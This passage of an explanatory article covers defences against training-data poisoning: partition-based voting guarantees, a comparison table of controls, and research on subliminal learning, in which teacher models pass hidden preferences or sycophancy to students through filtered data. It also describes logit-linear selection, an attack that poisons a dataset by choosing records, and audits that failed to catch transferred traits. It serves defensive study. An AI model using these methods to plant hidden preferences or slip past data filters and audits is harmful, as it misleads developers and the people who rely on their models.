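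The rule works better when an attacker takes over an existing address. If other websites still show the breeder's photograph with its caption, the truck at her old address has no support. Similarly, a developer could compare Wikipedia snapshots from different months and keep only the sentences that appear in both. This would remove a false sentence that editors deleted between snapshots, but not one that nobody noticed, and it would delay the use of new material.

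The NSA advises organisations that lack the resources to vet web-crawled datasets not to use them until some kind of trust infrastructure exists.

### One record, one model in a thousand

Both documents recommend ensembles, groups of models that answer the same question. The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests training models on different datasets or subsets and investigating any that give unusual answers, though it warns that this may be impractically expensive for lower-risk uses. If all the models train on the same data, one poisoned record can affect them all.

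Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divided the data so that they could prove a limit on the damage. Their method has three steps:

1. Use a hash of each record to assign it to one of k groups.
2. Train a separate model on each group.
3. Let every model vote on each new input, and return the answer with the most votes.

A record's group depends only on the record itself, so adding a poisoned picture doesn't move any other picture to a different group and can change only one of the k models. The researchers also sorted the records and fixed the random choices in training, because otherwise the other models might change their votes by chance.

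Suppose there are 1,000 models, and 620 of them say "cat" and 380 say "dog". At worst, each poisoned picture turns one vote for "cat" into a vote for "dog", which reduces the lead by two. After 119 changed votes, "cat" still wins by 501 to 499. A 120th produces a tie at 500, which the method settles in favour of the class with the lower number. The general formula for the number of insertions or deletions that an answer is certain to survive is

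ρ = ⌊(n_c − max over c' ≠ c of (n_c' + [1 if c' < c, otherwise 0])) / 2⌋

where n_c is the number of votes for the winning class c, n_c' is the number for another class c', and the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. If "dog" is class 1 and "cat" is class 2, ρ is (620 − 381)/2, or 119.5, rounded down to 119. If the numbering is the other way round, "cat" wins the tie and ρ is 120.

Altering an existing picture counts as deleting one record and inserting another. The new version may have a different hash and be assigned to another group, so each altered picture can change two votes. A guarantee against 119 insertions or deletions therefore covers only 59 altered pictures.

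The guarantee doesn't depend on how the attacker made the poison, so it covers clean-label attacks too. A developer who has only the possibly poisoned dataset can count the votes and conclude that, if an attacker inserted no more than 119 records, the clean dataset would have produced the same answer. That answer could still be wrong, because models trained on clean data can also make mistakes.

According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), aggregation defences, in which many models vote on each prediction, also protect against backdoors, assuming the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on clean data. They give no comparable guarantee against an adversarial image submitted after training, which may change hundreds of votes at once because an image made to fool one model can also fool others.

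The proven limits vary greatly with the task. For at least half of the test images, Levine and Feizi guaranteed the answer against more than 500 insertions or deletions on MNIST, 20 on a set of traffic signs and nine on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures. When the attacker could change only labels, and each model could learn from all the pictures but only its own group's labels, the limits rose to more than 600 changed labels on MNIST and 300 on CIFAR-10.

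A much better guarantee may not be possible. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that this method comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection if each model learns from its data as efficiently as possible.

### The cost for large language models

Splitting the 260 billion tokens used for Souly's 13-billion-parameter model into 1,000 groups would give each model 260 million tokens. At the same ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, this is enough for a 13-million-parameter model, which would write far worse than the original. Voting among the small models can't supply knowledge that none of them has. If the developer kept all 1,000 models at 13 billion parameters, each would have far too little text to learn from, and she would have to run all of them to generate each token.

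Votes on the next word also tend to be close, since many words may fit. If 300 of 1,000 models vote for "large", 280 for "big" and the rest for other words, the guarantee covers only nine or ten inserted documents. Guaranteeing a token against 250 inserted documents would require a lead of about 500 votes.

The theorem's guarantee is also stated in terms of records, but attackers can buy whole domains. Protection against 119 insertions is little help when an attacker can cheaply buy control of tens of thousands of pictures. A developer could instead group records by domain, so that all the pictures from one domain go to the same model. The guarantee would then apply to compromised domains, and an attacker would need at least 120 of them to overturn a vote of 620 to 380.

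### The controls compared

The table includes two controls from earlier cases, adversarial training and changes to snapshot timing, because they partly fill gaps left by the other controls. "Poison at the source" means material that was already on a page when the curator or crawler first copied it.

| Control | Expired domains | Timed edits | Poison at the source | Clean-label poison | Adversarial inputs after training |
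|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes and signatures | Stop the swap if the curator hashed the original file | No protection once the edit is in the signed snapshot | No protection | No protection if the curator signed the altered picture | No protection |
| Append-only provenance record | Helps find affected records | Helps find affected records | Helps find affected records | Helps find affected records | No protection |
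| AI bill of materials | Shows which models used the dataset | Shows which models used the snapshot | Shows which models used the source, if listed | Shows which models used the source, if listed | No protection |
| Supplier certificate | Depends on the supplier's checks | Depends on the supplier's checks | Depends on the supplier's checks | Depends on the supplier's checks | No protection |
| Quarantine and anomaly filtering | Catch crude replacements | Miss plausible sentences | Catch gibberish better than ordinary prose | Often miss it | No protection, unless the operator also screens inputs |
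| Agreement between sources | Works if other sites keep the original | Works if editors correct the page between snapshots | Fails if the attacker controls enough sites | Fails if the attacker controls enough sites | No protection |
| Random or delayed snapshots | No protection | Reduce the chance of success | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| Partition-based training | Limits the effect of a small number of records | Limits the effect of a small number of records | Limits the effect of a small number of records | Limits the effect of a small number of records | No guarantee |
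| Adversarial training | No protection | No protection | Little evidence | Undid most of the damage in one attack on a whole dataset | Partial protection within a perturbation budget |

The last column is nearly empty because a developer could verify every training image by hand and still produce a model that a few small pixel changes can fool.

### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

Controls that inspect content work only if a good enough filter can tell harmful data from harmless data. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme case in *Subliminal Learning* and found that a language model can pass on a preference through data that never mentions it.

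In the experiment, the researchers gave a language model, the "teacher", an instruction such as "You love owls". They asked it to continue short sequences of three-digit numbers, and discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested format. They then fine-tuned a "student" on the remaining sequences. The student had the same base model as the teacher but never received the instruction about owls. When asked to name its favourite animal, it still often gave the teacher's.

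*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud's team found subliminal learning reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. In Qwen2.5-7B, a public model, it appeared for only four animals: cat, penguin, panda and phoenix.

Later researchers repeated the design on public models and found that the result depends heavily on how the student is trained. Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them, whose size is set by the rank. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that loved cats. A student with the smallest possible addition, rank 1, named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student that could change all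 its parameters.

When Feng and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each LoRA rank, the lowest ranks transferred the preference most strongly. The preference also transferred strongly when they trained all of the student's parameters on 500,000 examples. The number of different examples mattered more than the length of training, since 40 passes over 10,000 sequences didn't have the same effect as adding new ones. Nief and colleagues had concluded that the transfer was an artefact of LoRA, because it was strongest at middle ranks and vanished when they trained all the parameters, but they had used one learning rate for every rank.

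### When the preference failed to transfer

The table lists conditions that weakened or prevented transfer.

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| The student had a different base model from the teacher | No transfer in Cloud's experiments, weak transfer in Feng's |
| The base model was Llama-3.2-3B, DeepSeek-7B or Phi-3-mini | No meaningful transfer |
| The teacher's instruction concerned a whole statement, such as "AI is superior to humans" | No transfer |
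| The student had the default system prompt in training but none in the test | It named the wolf 12.9% of the time, against 50.4% with the same prompt |
| The student trained all its parameters on 25,800 examples | It named the cat 3% of the time |

*Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) reports the failures with the three base models and with whole statements. It also reports stronger results from adding a computed direction to the teacher's activations instead of giving the teacher an instruction, which transferred the preference in all four models tested. A model that resists the original experiment may therefore still be vulnerable to a better attack.

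A simple calculation suggests why a shared starting point matters. Let Δ be the difference between the teacher's parameters and the ones that both models started with. Let J be the matrix of rates at which the outputs change with the parameters. At first, the student's outputs differ from the teacher's by roughly JΔ, and training to reduce this difference changes the student's parameters by

η × JᵀJΔ

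where η is the step size. The overlap between this change and Δ is η × ‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher's parameters or at right angles to them, whatever the outputs are about. If the two models start with unrelated parameters, the argument no longer holds. It also applies only loosely to the number experiment, where the teacher's preference came from an instruction and not from a change in its parameters.

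Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, tested the idea with small networks. They trained a teacher to recognise handwritten digits and gave it extra outputs that played no part in the task. They then trained a student only to reproduce those extra outputs on random noise. The student could classify digits much better than chance, but only if it had started with the same parameters as the teacher.

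### What this means for filters and provenance

A filter that allows only numbers is far stricter than any developer could apply to web text, yet it didn't block the preference. In Madl (2026), *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, students learned from a teacher's probabilities for each token, with only the target, such as a company's name, left out. The students' probability of producing that name still rose to 0.40 on average, because the teacher had also raised the probabilities of related tokens. A model can therefore learn to favour a name that has been removed from its training data.

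Filtering sometimes fails because the filter misses clues that can be detected. In Feng and colleagues' phantom transfer experiment, a teacher model answered everyday questions while favouring, for example, the United Kingdom. The experimenters removed every answer that mentioned the country and used another model, which knew the target, to look for subtler signs. Student models still learned the preference, even when their base model differed from the teacher's. But later researchers found faint clues in the remaining answers that people and models could often identify, so a better filter might have caught them.

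An attacker may not even have to write anything. In logit-linear selection, which Feng and colleagues also tested, he chooses records from an existing dataset of prompts, each with a preferred answer r⁺ and a rejected answer r⁻. He gives each record the score

w = [log P(r⁺ | p, s) − log P(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p)]

P is the probability that a model gives an answer, p is the prompt, and s is an instruction such as "You really love owls". The score is high if the instruction makes the model favour the preferred answer more strongly. The attacker keeps the highest-scoring records, and in some settings a student trained on them starts to favour owls. Every record is genuine and unaltered, so checks on its hash, signature and history all pass. The attacker poisons the dataset by choosing which records to keep, and a provenance system would reveal this only if it also recorded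 who selected them and how.

Provenance can still help more than content filters here. A developer who knows which model generated her data can refuse data from a model she doesn't trust, especially one with the same base as her own. Anyone who fine-tunes a popular public model is easier to attack this way, because an attacker can download the same base. Most of this research concerns simple preferences, though, and Feng and colleagues consider it an open question which more complex behaviours can transfer. Madl did transfer sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user's false claims, at about 63% of its strength in the teacher, and none of the four audits he tried detected it.

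### Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act

The two sets of guidance are advice, but the EU's AI Act makes protection against these attacks a legal duty for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets credit. Article 15(5) requires these systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the protection must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to several kinds of attack, which the Act names separately:

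- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which manipulates pretrained components used in training
- adversarial examples or model evasion
- confidentiality attacks and model flaws

This list separates two things that the NSA's remark about adversarial examples in datasets combines. A company that sells a high-risk system can't meet the whole requirement with signed datasets and supplier certificates, because these don't protect against adversarial inputs. Adversarial training isn't enough either, because it doesn't show where the training data came from.

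The Act requires measures that suit the circumstances and the risks, but it doesn't prescribe a method or a test score. A system trained on a hospital's own scans may therefore need different controls from one built on a pretrained model from the web. Article 15 doesn't cover every AI product. For example, the developer of an app that tells cats from dogs would normally have no duty under it.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The EU has since postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).
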